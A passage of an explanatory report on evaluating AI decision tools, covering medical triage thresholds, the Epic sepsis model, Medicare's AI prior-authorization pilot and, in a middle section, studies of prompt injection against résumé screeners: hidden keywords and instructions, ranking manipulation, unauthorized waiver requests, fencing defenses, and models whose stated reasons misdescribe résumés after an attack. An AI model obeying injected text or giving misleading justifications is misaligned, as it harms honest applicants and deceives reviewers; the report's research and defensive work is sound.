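They tested this by stating in the prompt how many times worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary trip. When the stated ratio was five or ten, the share of emergencies GPT-5-mini referred rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The larger GPT and DeepSeek models generally followed the ratio closely when they could reason before answering. Claude models moved in the right direction, but less than the ratio implied. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek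 models barely responded.

If a prompt states no ratio, the model still behaves as though it had been given one. This implied ratio varied between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model. A hospital that installs a new version could therefore change how readily it refers patients without intending to.

Yamin and colleagues caution that a badly placed threshold does not explain the whole gap. At the same rate of unnecessary referrals, GPT-5-mini's probability estimates should have identified more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did, so the chatbot may not have applied any single consistent rule. The prompting result also suggests that more than the threshold was involved, because lowering a threshold usually adds some unnecessary referrals, and the model improved without adding any.

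The reanalysis also could not reproduce the product that Ramaswamy's team tested. That version is no longer available, and OpenAI has not disclosed its hidden instructions, safeguards or configuration. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence about the models, but its explanation of the chatbot's failure is an informed guess.

It also shares the original study's shortage of emergencies. The AUROC of 0.99 is weaker evidence because all 64 positive cases are variants of two scenarios. A broader analysis with 640 emergencies from 20 scenarios still gave AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.94, but in most of those cases the physicians would also have accepted a visit to a doctor within 48 hours.

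### When a model's probabilities are wrong

The formula works only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated. For example, among patients to whom it gives a 20% chance of an emergency, about 20% should turn out to have one. Most of the models that Yamin and colleagues tested were poorly calibrated, even though they ranked patients well.

For example, a model might assign a 5% probability of an emergency to a group of patients of whom 20% have one. With a cost ratio of 5, the threshold is 17%, so these patients belong in the emergency room, but the model's estimate would keep them at home. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital collect a modest number of its own cases, have clinicians review them, and pick the threshold that gives the lowest total cost on those cases. This can correct a consistent bias in the probabilities, provided the model ranks patients well by risk and the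 hospital rechecks the threshold over time.

A model's reported confidence is not a dependable sign that its answer is right. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the difference disappeared once Ramaswamy and colleagues adjusted for case difficulty. Having a model review its own answer may not help much either. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how often ten models agreed with their own answers when evaluating them. The more consistent models reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as a safety check.

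### How a safety score can hide missed emergencies

The definition of a safe answer can also conceal errors. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three language models on 200 invented patients with fever, based on statistics from 1,200 real visits to Nigerian primary health centers. Both researchers work at Iyawo Health, a company that runs an AI triage service in Nigeria. For each patient, the model had to choose between treatment at the health center, referral to a hospital that day and immediate referral. Immediate referral was the right answer in 100 cases.

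All three models scored 100% on the benchmark's original safety score, which counted an emergency as safely handled unless the model chose treatment at the health center. Gabriel and Olawuyi then counted only immediate referrals as correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B still scored 100%, but Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, fell to 23% because it had chosen same-day referral for 77 of the 100 emergencies. ChatGPT Health would also have scored 100% under the original method, because whenever it missed an emergency, it told the patient to see a doctor within 48 hours.

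A strict count of emergencies isn't enough by itself, because a program that sends everyone to the hospital immediately would get a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came fairly close to doing that with the moderately urgent patients, sending 85% of them for immediate care. Gabriel and Olawuyi therefore assigned a cost to each kind of error and compared the models under three sets of costs:

| Priority | Option with the lowest cost |
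|---|---|
| Avoid missed emergencies | Refer everyone immediately, without a model |
| Avoid overloading hospitals | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Balance the two | Llama 3.3 70B |

The model that downgraded 77 emergencies had the lowest cost when hospital capacity mattered most, which is a reason for caution about choosing a model by a single cost figure. Half the cases in the calculation were also emergencies, a far higher share than a health center would normally see. Some of the paper's labels for types of failure contradict its own definitions, so the raw counts are more useful.

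### What written cases leave out

A written case gives the model facts that somebody has already selected, whereas a real patient may mention a sore arm and forget to mention the chest pain. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) makes this point about an OpenAI model that outperformed attending physicians on real emergency department cases. Even the limited information at first triage came from notes that physicians had written and organized. The paper argues that a model that can identify the right question may still not ask it, because training rewards continuing from the text it has, not identifying what is missing.

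Researchers disagree about which way this biases the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real performance is probably worse than their figures, since their cases were complete and clear. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera reply that the test prohibited follow-up questions, which real users can answer, and that patients misreport symptoms as well as omit them. The second view seems better supported, because neither study tested a conversation with a patient. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician at the University of California, San Francisco, writes in a commentary on the new triage research that real-world triage will be the decisive test, and that human clinicians currently have the advantage there.

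Written test cases also don't reflect how common emergencies are among the public. In the main set that Yamin and colleagues used, one case in nine was an emergency. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 people who consult a chatbot have an emergency. A system that catches 95% of emergencies and needlessly refers 12% of everyone else would refer 95 people who need urgent care and 1,188 who don't. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip, the harm from the unnecessary trips outweighs the benefit of the 95 correct referrals. A referral threshold that worked well on the test set could therefore be a poor choice for the public.

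Some developers build triage systems that execute written clinical guidelines instead of relying on a model's judgment, but these systems also need testing on the kinds of patients who will use them.

### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

Unlike written cases, patient records reflect the real mix of patients, and they can show whether a score measures the right thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used records to test an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The study found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

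This happened because the algorithm predicted future health care costs, and its users treated the result as a measure of illness. But costs also depend on access to care. If two people have equally severe diabetes and one has trouble getting to a doctor, that person will have fewer appointments and lower bills. The algorithm will then predict lower costs and give that person a lower score, making them less likely to be offered additional care even though they already get too little.

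Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A test that only compared predicted and actual costs could have missed the problem, because the algorithm might predict costs very well. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness.

The failure lies in choosing cost as the target, so software that predicted cost more accurately would not fix it. The study's method is limited because medical records are less complete for people who seldom see a doctor. An undiagnosed illness would not count toward a patient's need, so the true gap could be larger than the records suggest.

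### The Epic sepsis score

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record systems to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had published much evidence on its accuracy.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. This means that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time. MedCity News (2021) incorrectly reported that the model classified 63% of patients correctly.

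The alerts were not much use. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at standard settings and 12% of its alerts were correct. At Michigan, 7% of hospital stays involved sepsis. These figures imply that among 1,000 stays, about 70 patients would have sepsis and the model would flag about 190 patients, 23 of them correctly. The other 47 patients with sepsis would get no alert.

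Epic had reported much better results, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Part of the difference came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases, and it wouldn't change the AUROC.

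Later studies broadly supported the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies covering more than 900,000 patients or hospital stays and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Results differed greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

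Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and it did better at every site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one.

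Even the better model needed its alert threshold set locally. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. False alarms also remained common. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop it within the next 12 hours.

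### What patient records leave out

The 2026 study identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated would therefore count as not having had it. If the model also failed to flag that patient, the miss would count as a correct prediction. Lenders' data have the same kind of gap, because they don't show whether rejected borrowers would have repaid.

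The software can also influence the records that researchers use to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help classify the patient as having sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the accuracy they measured. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old model, so the comparison can't rule out that those alerts were already having the same effect.

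An alert may be accurate but not useful if it comes after a doctor already suspects sepsis. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could partly reflect that suspicion. The new version still performed fairly well when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that the result can depend on which sign researchers choose. Under one definition of sepsis, counting only predictions made before the first order for a lactic acid test cut the AUROC to 0.75, while using the first orders for cultures and antibiotics did not lower it.

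The researchers' calculation excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the new model is unreliable during that time if a blood count is not yet available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

The study did not measure whether the alerts reduced deaths. A correct alert helps only if someone reads it in time and changes the patient's treatment. Testing that requires a study of staff at work, such as one researchers ran in Kenyan clinics.

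## Deliberate manipulation: laboratory tests and counts from real applications

The triage and sepsis studies used honest information. But in ordinary use, the person who supplies a document usually wants a particular decision, and sometimes the employee who operates the system does too.

### Who gains

Job applicants and borrowers have the most obvious motive, which is to get the job or loan. A property claimant gains by making damage look worse than it is, and a 911 caller who exaggerates may get an ambulance sooner. A clinic that words its letters to suit an insurer's model gets paid for more treatments, though some of its patients may need them. Insiders can gain from either an acceptance or a rejection, since a recruiter might want to help a friend get hired or keep a rival out.

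Manipulation by insiders can be very expensive. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites research from Colombia, where local officials learned the rule that decided who qualified for a social program. The manipulation that followed, which seems to have required only knowledge of the rule, amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

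### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

Most research on prompt injection tests attacks that the researchers wrote themselves. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for real attacks by searching 196,682 résumés held by the hiring company hireEZ for text that software can read but a person looking at the page cannot see. Of these résumés, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants with jobs and covered July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several suppliers' applicant tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

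The team built two detectors. The first uses simple visual rules to find text that would be hard to see, then asks a language model whether each passage looks like deliberate manipulation or an accident of formatting. The second gives a model an image of each page along with the text extracted from the file, and asks it what appears only in the text. Both detectors produced results for 62,029 résumés, and the researchers checked some of these by hand:

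| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| First detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The researchers estimated from these checks that about 86% of the first detector's flags were right, compared with 93% of the second's. They used the first for the full count because it cost about $20 for the whole collection instead of $2,680. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% in the matching product and 0.91% in the tracking systems.

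This 1% is not quite the conservative lower bound that Zhang and colleagues call it. If 14% of the flags are wrong, about 1,750 of the flagged résumés were manipulated, or 0.9% of the total. The true figure could also be much higher. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found no manipulation, but up to about 3% of all unflagged résumés could still have been manipulated. At that rate, the detectors would have missed more manipulated résumés than they found.

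### Mostly keywords, and fewer since 2024

More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden keywords but no instructions. Applicants had added lists of skills, descriptions of experience, or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Hidden instructions to the screening model made up 9.5% of the cases in the matching product and 4.3% in the tracking systems. Roughly 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained such instructions.

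The study counts both kinds as prompt injection. But a model that reads a hidden list of skills can still be doing its task, using information that the applicant concealed from human readers. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening, presumably to get past keyword searches. Most of the 1% is therefore an older kind of manipulation than the study's title suggests.

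The trend is also less alarming than the study's abstract suggests by emphasizing a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. In the tracking systems, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The matching product's rate fell from about 1.5% to 1.0% over its 17 months, although its estimated number of manipulated résumés grew because hireEZ received more résumés overall. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they did not test either explanation.

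These are counts of attempts. Nobody knows whether any of the 2,030 applicants gained an interview, because the data did not include hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to try attacks on working systems. hireEZ, which employs one of the study's authors, has a commercial interest in the subject because it has built both detectors into its products.

Some existing defenses are nearly useless because they look for commands, while most manipulation uses keywords, such as a list of programming languages. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of them manipulated. Two of the tools, designed to recognize injected instructions, found only seven and five of the 100. The third found 87 but also flagged almost all the honest résumés. The comparison favored the new detectors, because both had already caught the 100 manipulated résumés used in the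 test.

### Whether injected text changes a ranking

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether manipulation succeeds, though only in a laboratory. The researchers had two models rank pools of ten invented applicants for an IT support job, then added a short text to a résumé that either praised the candidate or told the model how to rank them. Neither text mentioned any new qualification.

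When all ten applicants were equally qualified, either the praise or the instruction moved a résumé up about four places in DeepSeek-V3.2's ranking. The most it could rise on average was 4.5 places, because the average starting position among ten is 5.5. In GPT-4o-mini's ranking, the praise moved a résumé up only 0.6 places and the instruction 2.4.

The researchers then mixed five applicants who had ten years of experience with five who had five years. They conclude that differences in applicant quality weaken the manipulation on average. That holds for most of their comparisons, but not when DeepSeek was given the instruction. Less experienced applicants who used the instruction rose 6.5 places on average. If they would otherwise have filled the bottom five positions, their average rank would have been eighth, and the instruction moved them almost to the top.

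The advantage shrank as more applicants used the same text, and it nearly vanished when eight of the ten did, because the text could not put them all first. In real hiring, about 1% of applicants try this, so an attempt still gives the largest advantage. Among 500 applications, that is five résumés. If all five reached the 50 that a recruiter reads, they would displace up to five honest applicants, and the employer would probably never notice.

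Baxi and colleagues used one job description, very small pools and two models that are now well behind the best, so their figures are more useful for understanding when manipulation is likely to work than for estimating how often it works today.

### Separating permissions, rules and candidate text

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) covers manipulation by insiders as well as applicants. The researchers audited four open-weight models (which anyone can download) as résumé screeners: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They created 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, adding or removing particular qualifications so that they knew which version was stronger.

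For the insider test, the researchers used 56 of the résumés. A user without the necessary authority asked the screener to waive a mandatory requirement and shortlist the candidate. When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models complied about 65% of the time. The researchers then stated in the prompt which requests each role could make. The application supplied the user's role separately, so a user could not gain authority by claiming to be an administrator. These changes cut compliance to 6%. Marking the user's words throughout, so the model could distinguish them from the organization's instructions, reduced it to about 1%.

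A screener that refused every request would score even better on that test, but it would also block legitimate exceptions. Roy and colleagues therefore also tested requests from authorized administrators. With both controls in place, three of the four models followed all the administrators' requests.

Requests hidden inside résumés were harder to stop. Roy and colleagues report that separating candidate text from instructions reduced compliance from about 96% to below 6%, but the results varied by model. GPT-OSS-120B resisted the requests once the prompt warned that a résumé is evidence and never a source of instructions. For MiniMax and DeepSeek, the warning worked well when combined with marking the whole résumé. Nemotron continued to follow embedded instructions even with both measures. An employer therefore can't assume that the low figure applies to its supplier's model.

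All these controls are instructions that the model may not follow. Roy and colleagues say the surrounding application has to verify who the user is and enforce permissions for consequential actions. If ordinary software records waivers only from administrators, a model that has been persuaded to grant a waiver can't issue one.

### Order effects and unreliable reasons

The audit also found that the order of the résumés affected the models' choices, a weakness someone could exploit without hidden text. When comparing two résumés, all four models chose the stronger candidate more often if that candidate's résumé came second. Nemotron and DeepSeek chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when that résumé came first. With four résumés, the strongest was most likely to be chosen when it came last. An employee who controls the order of the files could therefore favor someone without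 editing any résumé. When the order is accidental, such as the order in which applications arrived, the same bias is an ordinary failure rather than manipulation.

Showing each pair in both orders would expose many of these reversals. Scoring résumés one at a time avoids the comparison, and scores from 0 to 100 responded to changes in qualifications more reliably than yes-or-no answers did. But a score still needs a sensible threshold. MiniMax's average score for a software engineer fell from 72 to 59.5 when researchers removed three required qualifications, yet it shortlisted every version when asked for a yes or no, so the candidate could pass without any manipulation.

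Reading a model's reasons may not reveal manipulation, because an attack can change the reasons along with the decision. Roy and colleagues examined 2,191 cases in which the model's original decision was the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The attack reversed 93 of those decisions, and in all 93 the model's reasons contained a problem that was absent before the attack. In one example, the model changed a qualification from "not met" to "met" although the résumé had not changed, so a reviewer who saw only the decision and the reasons would find them consistent.

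If the decision has changed but the evidence has not, the reasons must usually misdescribe the evidence or contradict the decision, which makes the 93 out of 93 less surprising. In another eight cases, only 0.4% of the decisions that survived an attack, the decision stayed the same but its justification became faulty. This could matter if the applicant later challenged the refusal. Reviewers need to compare the reasons with the résumé, which takes much of the time the software was supposed to save.

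### Filters and fences

In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) tried to measure how much each type of defense contributes. The free program of the same name first strips a résumé of hidden content, odd characters and phrases that resemble instructions. It then puts what remains inside a clearly marked block and tells the screening model to treat everything in the block as data.

The test used 104 invented documents, 72 of them containing attacks. Without any defense, all 72 attacks succeeded. With the filters alone, 12 (16.7%) succeeded because the attacker had rephrased the instruction. With the fence, none succeeded, even when Barach switched off all the filters.

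That last result follows from the design of the test. Barach used a simulated screener instead of a real language model. It was programmed to obey instructions outside the fence and ignore those inside it, so the fence could not fail. Barach acknowledges this and expects real models to respect a fence only partly. Nemotron's behavior in the audit by Roy and colleagues supports that expectation. The test does show that a filter built around known phrases leaves gaps, which is useful but was fairly predictable.

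The program's detector missed four attacks, all of them rephrased instructions in plain view. Hidden text was detectable whatever it said, because honest applicants seldom put any in their résumés. An applicant can avoid the detector by leaving the instruction visible, but then any recruiter who opens the file can read it. This protection fails if nobody opens the file, and it does not catch a false qualification stated openly, which only a reference check or a skills test would uncover.

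Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead of rejecting them automatically, and the hireEZ figures support this. If 14% of the 2,030 flags were wrong, automatic rejection would have wrongly excluded about 280 people. Many of the errors Zhang and colleagues found came from decorative text, watermarks left by file converters, and unusual headers. ResumeShield does not yet handle PDF files, the format in which Zhang and colleagues looked for hidden text.

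### Gaming a phone-based credit score

Borrowers can change their behavior as well as their documents. In Kenya, lending apps score people partly by how they use their phones. If borrowers learn that people who make many calls get larger loans, they can make more calls. Researchers tested how easily people could game such a score around the time that 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding.

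*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The researchers built an app that imitated digital lenders' apps. Financial regulations kept them from making loans, so they offered weekly rewards of up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people whose phone use resembled, for example, that of a high earner. The average payout was similar in size to a typical digital loan.

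The researchers first measured how hard each behavior was to change by paying people to change it, such as a few shillings for every text sent. Their model assumes that each further change is more troublesome than the last. Let β be the payment per action, *d* the number of extra actions and *c* the difficulty of that behavior. The person gains β*d* and bears a cost of ½*cd*². The net gain is largest when one more action would cost as much as it pays, so that β = *cd*, or

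*d* = β/*c*.

In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) put *c* at 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, with payments in US cents. A reward of one cent per action would therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week but about two extra calls.

A standard scoring rule doesn't account for this difference. Its weights are the ones that best fit behavior recorded before anyone had a reason to change it. The researchers instead chose weights that should fit best after people have responded to the rule. In the version they used to identify high earners, this cut the penalty for each text sent from 0.40 to 0.11 cents, but the reward for each call only from 0.63 to 0.54 cents.

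They then randomly assigned people to one rule or the other, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it along with a calculator that showed what different behavior would earn. Disclosure reduced the standard rule's performance by 23% and the alternative's by 9.3%, with a margin of error for the latter from about 1% to 18%. On data from weeks without rewards, the alternative was only about 1% less accurate than the standard rule.

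This matters for people who want to know why a lender refused them, because companies often argue that they must keep their scores secret to prevent gaming. Secrecy did give some protection in this experiment. Participants who knew only that they should act like high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though these estimates were imprecise. But each challenge lasted a week, and real borrowers can share what they learn for years. The experiment suggests that a lender can explain its rule at a moderate cost if it gives less weight to behavior that is easy to fake.

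The experiment does not establish how well this would work for actual loans. Nobody in it could default, and the phone data explained only about 2% of the variation in people's incomes, so there was little accuracy to lose. The rules also used at most three or four behaviors, while a commercial score may use hundreds.

Measuring the difficulty of each behavior by experiment is expensive, so the 2026 appendix tests a cheaper method, asking people hypothetical questions. The survey answers gave most of the predicted benefit of the experimental measurements for the income rule, but they gave none for a rule that predicted intelligence.

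In the 2020 version of the study, Björkegren and colleagues also estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behavior 2.5 times as easily as someone at the 10th. A score that is easy to game therefore favors skilled manipulators over honest borrowers with the same income.

### When a defense harms honest borrowers

Borrowers can also pay someone else to improve their scores. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes US "credit repair" companies that, for a fee, add customers in name only to a stranger's well-managed credit card account. The account's good history then appears in the customer's record, although the customer is no more likely to repay a loan.

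A credit score's developer can defend against this by ignoring such shared accounts, and one initially did. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the score became significantly less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own. For them, a genuine shared account may be one of the few signs of how they handle credit. US rules also require lenders to consider accounts that applicants share with a spouse, so lenders can't treat every shared account as suspicious.

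### Medical records and claim photographs

Any PDF that a clinic sends to an insurer can also contain hidden text, and the same comparison between the visible page and the extracted text should detect it. A scanned fax is safer because the scan captures little that a person could not see on the paper. But a clinic can more easily overstate, in ordinary visible text, how long a patient tried physiotherapy, and no fence or hidden-text detector will catch that. The insurer would have to check the statement against other evidence, such as the physiotherapist's bills.

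Medical advice can also shift when a prompt contains no instruction or false statement. In the ChatGPT Health test, it sometimes shifted when family or friends played down the symptoms. A filter that searches for commands would not have flagged those prompts.

An altered photograph of a damaged car or kitchen presents the same false image to people and software, so comparing what each can see doesn't help detect it. An adjuster's visit or the original image file might. Vendors' figures are a weak guide to how common such photographs are. Verisk's survey of claims professionals, for example, leaves out fakes that nobody noticed.

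A detector's advertised accuracy can also mislead. If 100 of 10,000 claims contain an altered photograph, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims would flag 90 dishonest claimants and 495 honest ones. More than four in five of the people flagged for investigation would be honest.

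## Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot: a natural experiment and released records

Traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, has seldom required prior authorization, which private Medicare plans use widely. In 2023, the requirement applied to less than 1% of traditional Medicare's spending on Part B, which mainly covers outpatient care, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

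On January 1, 2026, Medicare began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies there now check requests for certain treatments, and the government encourages them to use AI. The rest of the country kept the old system. This created a natural experiment, in which a policy reaches some people and not others without researchers arranging it. A public-records lawsuit has also led to the release of internal documents about how the pilot runs from day to day.

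### What the pilot covers

The pilot applies to 13 medical services, according to Tahir's *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026). Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) gives the number as 41, probably because it divides the same list more finely. The most common service is an epidural steroid injection for back pain. Others include implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, and skin substitutes for wounds. Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) also lists deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and treatment for impotence. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, left out emergency care and anything that would be dangerous to delay.

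Doctors can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Treating first avoids a wait for care, but the review can hold up payment. Bair (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, warns that practices facing long payment holds might demand deposits or stop offering a treatment, so patients could lose access without anyone denying a request.

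Each state has one company handling its requests. CMS states in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible and that a human clinician must review every denial. CMS has published little else about what the software does. Bair lists its likely uses as pulling facts from medical records, picking out requests for closer review, and flagging files that seem to lack required evidence.

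The companies employ the clinicians who review denials, according to CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet*. The companies may deny requests that contain technical errors or too little documentation, so a denial doesn't always mean that a clinician considered the treatment unnecessary.

### How the companies earn money

CMS pays a company for denials that stand, and nothing for approvals. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the calculation, which amounts to

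payment = *B* × (1 − *D*) × 0.25 × *Q*.

*B* is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in that area has the treatment. *D* is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The formula includes *D* because the company can't take credit for those savings. *Q* is a quality multiplier based on measures such as accuracy and speed. It is 1 for companies that earn at least 85% of the available quality points, 0.95 for those that earn 60% to 84%, and 0.90 for the rest.

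If a treatment typically costs Medicare $1,000 and the earlier denial rate was 10%, a denial earns the company $225 with a top quality score and $202.50 with the lowest. A company whose score fell from the top band to the bottom would still earn more if it increased its paid denials by more than about 11%. The quality adjustment is therefore a weak deterrent by itself, although CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot.

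A company earns nothing from a denial if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval, and it must return the money if someone successfully appeals the denied claim. It also pays for reviewing every resubmission. These rules make a wrongful denial unprofitable only if the doctor persists.

Companies must also exempt doctors who submit at least ten requests and get at least 90% of them approved, though they may set a lower approval threshold. Virtix Health, the Washington contractor, set its threshold at 80%, according to its *WISeR Model* page, even though it can't earn money by denying exempt doctors' requests. This is some evidence against the idea that the companies simply maximize denials, but the exemptions also save Virtix the cost of reviewing many requests it would approve anyway.

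### The government's case

Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors can earn more by providing more services. CMS says it chose treatments that have published coverage criteria, a history of fraud or overuse, and risks for patients who don't need them, such as infection after an implant. The pilot does not change those coverage criteria. Doctors who request prior authorization learn whether Medicare will cover a treatment before they provide it.

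CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites earlier programs as evidence that prior authorization can work. Those programs reduced Medicare's spending on the services they covered, and in one, for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, CMS found no harm to the quality of care or access to it. But Medicare's regular claims contractors reviewed those requests, and CMS pays such contractors for the cost of their reviews, not a share of the savings, so the ambulance program did not test WISeR's payment design.

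### The fall in treatment

On October 26, 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published the first study of the pilot's effects, by Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University. They used Epic Cosmos, a database of more than 300 million patient records, to compare monthly use of the covered services in the six pilot states with use in all other states and the District of Columbia, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. The data covered the two years before the pilot and its first six months.

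Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the unadjusted changes:

| Services | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other covered services | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for the pilot but never included | −2% | +5% |

The comparison matters because use was already changing in other states. If the pilot states had followed the others, every 100 epidural injections would have become 114. Instead they became 93, about 18% fewer than 114. The researchers estimated a slightly smaller reduction of 15%, and one of about 20% for the other covered services.

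The last row of the table is a check on the method. It shows services that CMS had intended to include but never did, so the pilot should not have affected them. If their use had also fallen sharply in the pilot states, something other than the pilot would probably have been responsible. The same arithmetic gives a gap of about 7%, which was not statistically significant but may not be pure chance. Even if some other cause reduced all treatment in the pilot states by 7%, the unadjusted figures would still leave a fall of about 13% in both groups of covered services.

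This check is useful because CMS chose the states partly based on how many of the treatments they provided, rather than at random. Levin-Scherz says the chosen states had chronically high rates, and unusually high rates sometimes fall without any intervention.

Accounts differ on whose treatment the study counted. Levin-Scherz describes the data as covering people outside Medicare too, while the University of Minnesota, where Neprash works, says the comparison was among traditional Medicare patients. The university is more likely to be right. If Levin-Scherz is right, the effect on Medicare patients was probably larger than the study reports, because the data would include many people the pilot did not affect.

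### Why the effect faded

Epidural injections were down by about 21% in the pilot's first three months, but by only about 9% in the next three. The other covered services were down by 21% and then 18%. The researchers suggest that the companies fixed early problems, that doctors learned how to meet the requirements, or both. Exemptions for doctors with high approval rates can't explain the change, because they began in July.

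Some doctors may have learned to attach evidence they already had, which would be harmless, while others may have learned which phrases win approval. The study can't distinguish between these two kinds of learning.

Postponed treatment could also have contributed. Tahir describes a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drove two and a half hours for his regular injection in February, learned on arrival that he needed approval, and got the injection about a month later. If doctors would normally have given 100 injections in each quarter but gave 79 in the first and 91 in the second, ten of those 91 might have been left over from the first quarter. Only 81 would then have gone to patients who were due in the second quarter, and the pilot would have been holding back almost as many people as in the first.

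### Wasteful or needed care

The study counts treatments but doesn't assess whether patients needed them. If doctors gave 85 injections where they would otherwise have given 100, the missing 15 might all have been useless, all necessary, or a mix. Neprash says the key question the study can't yet answer is whether patients needed the treatments they didn't get.

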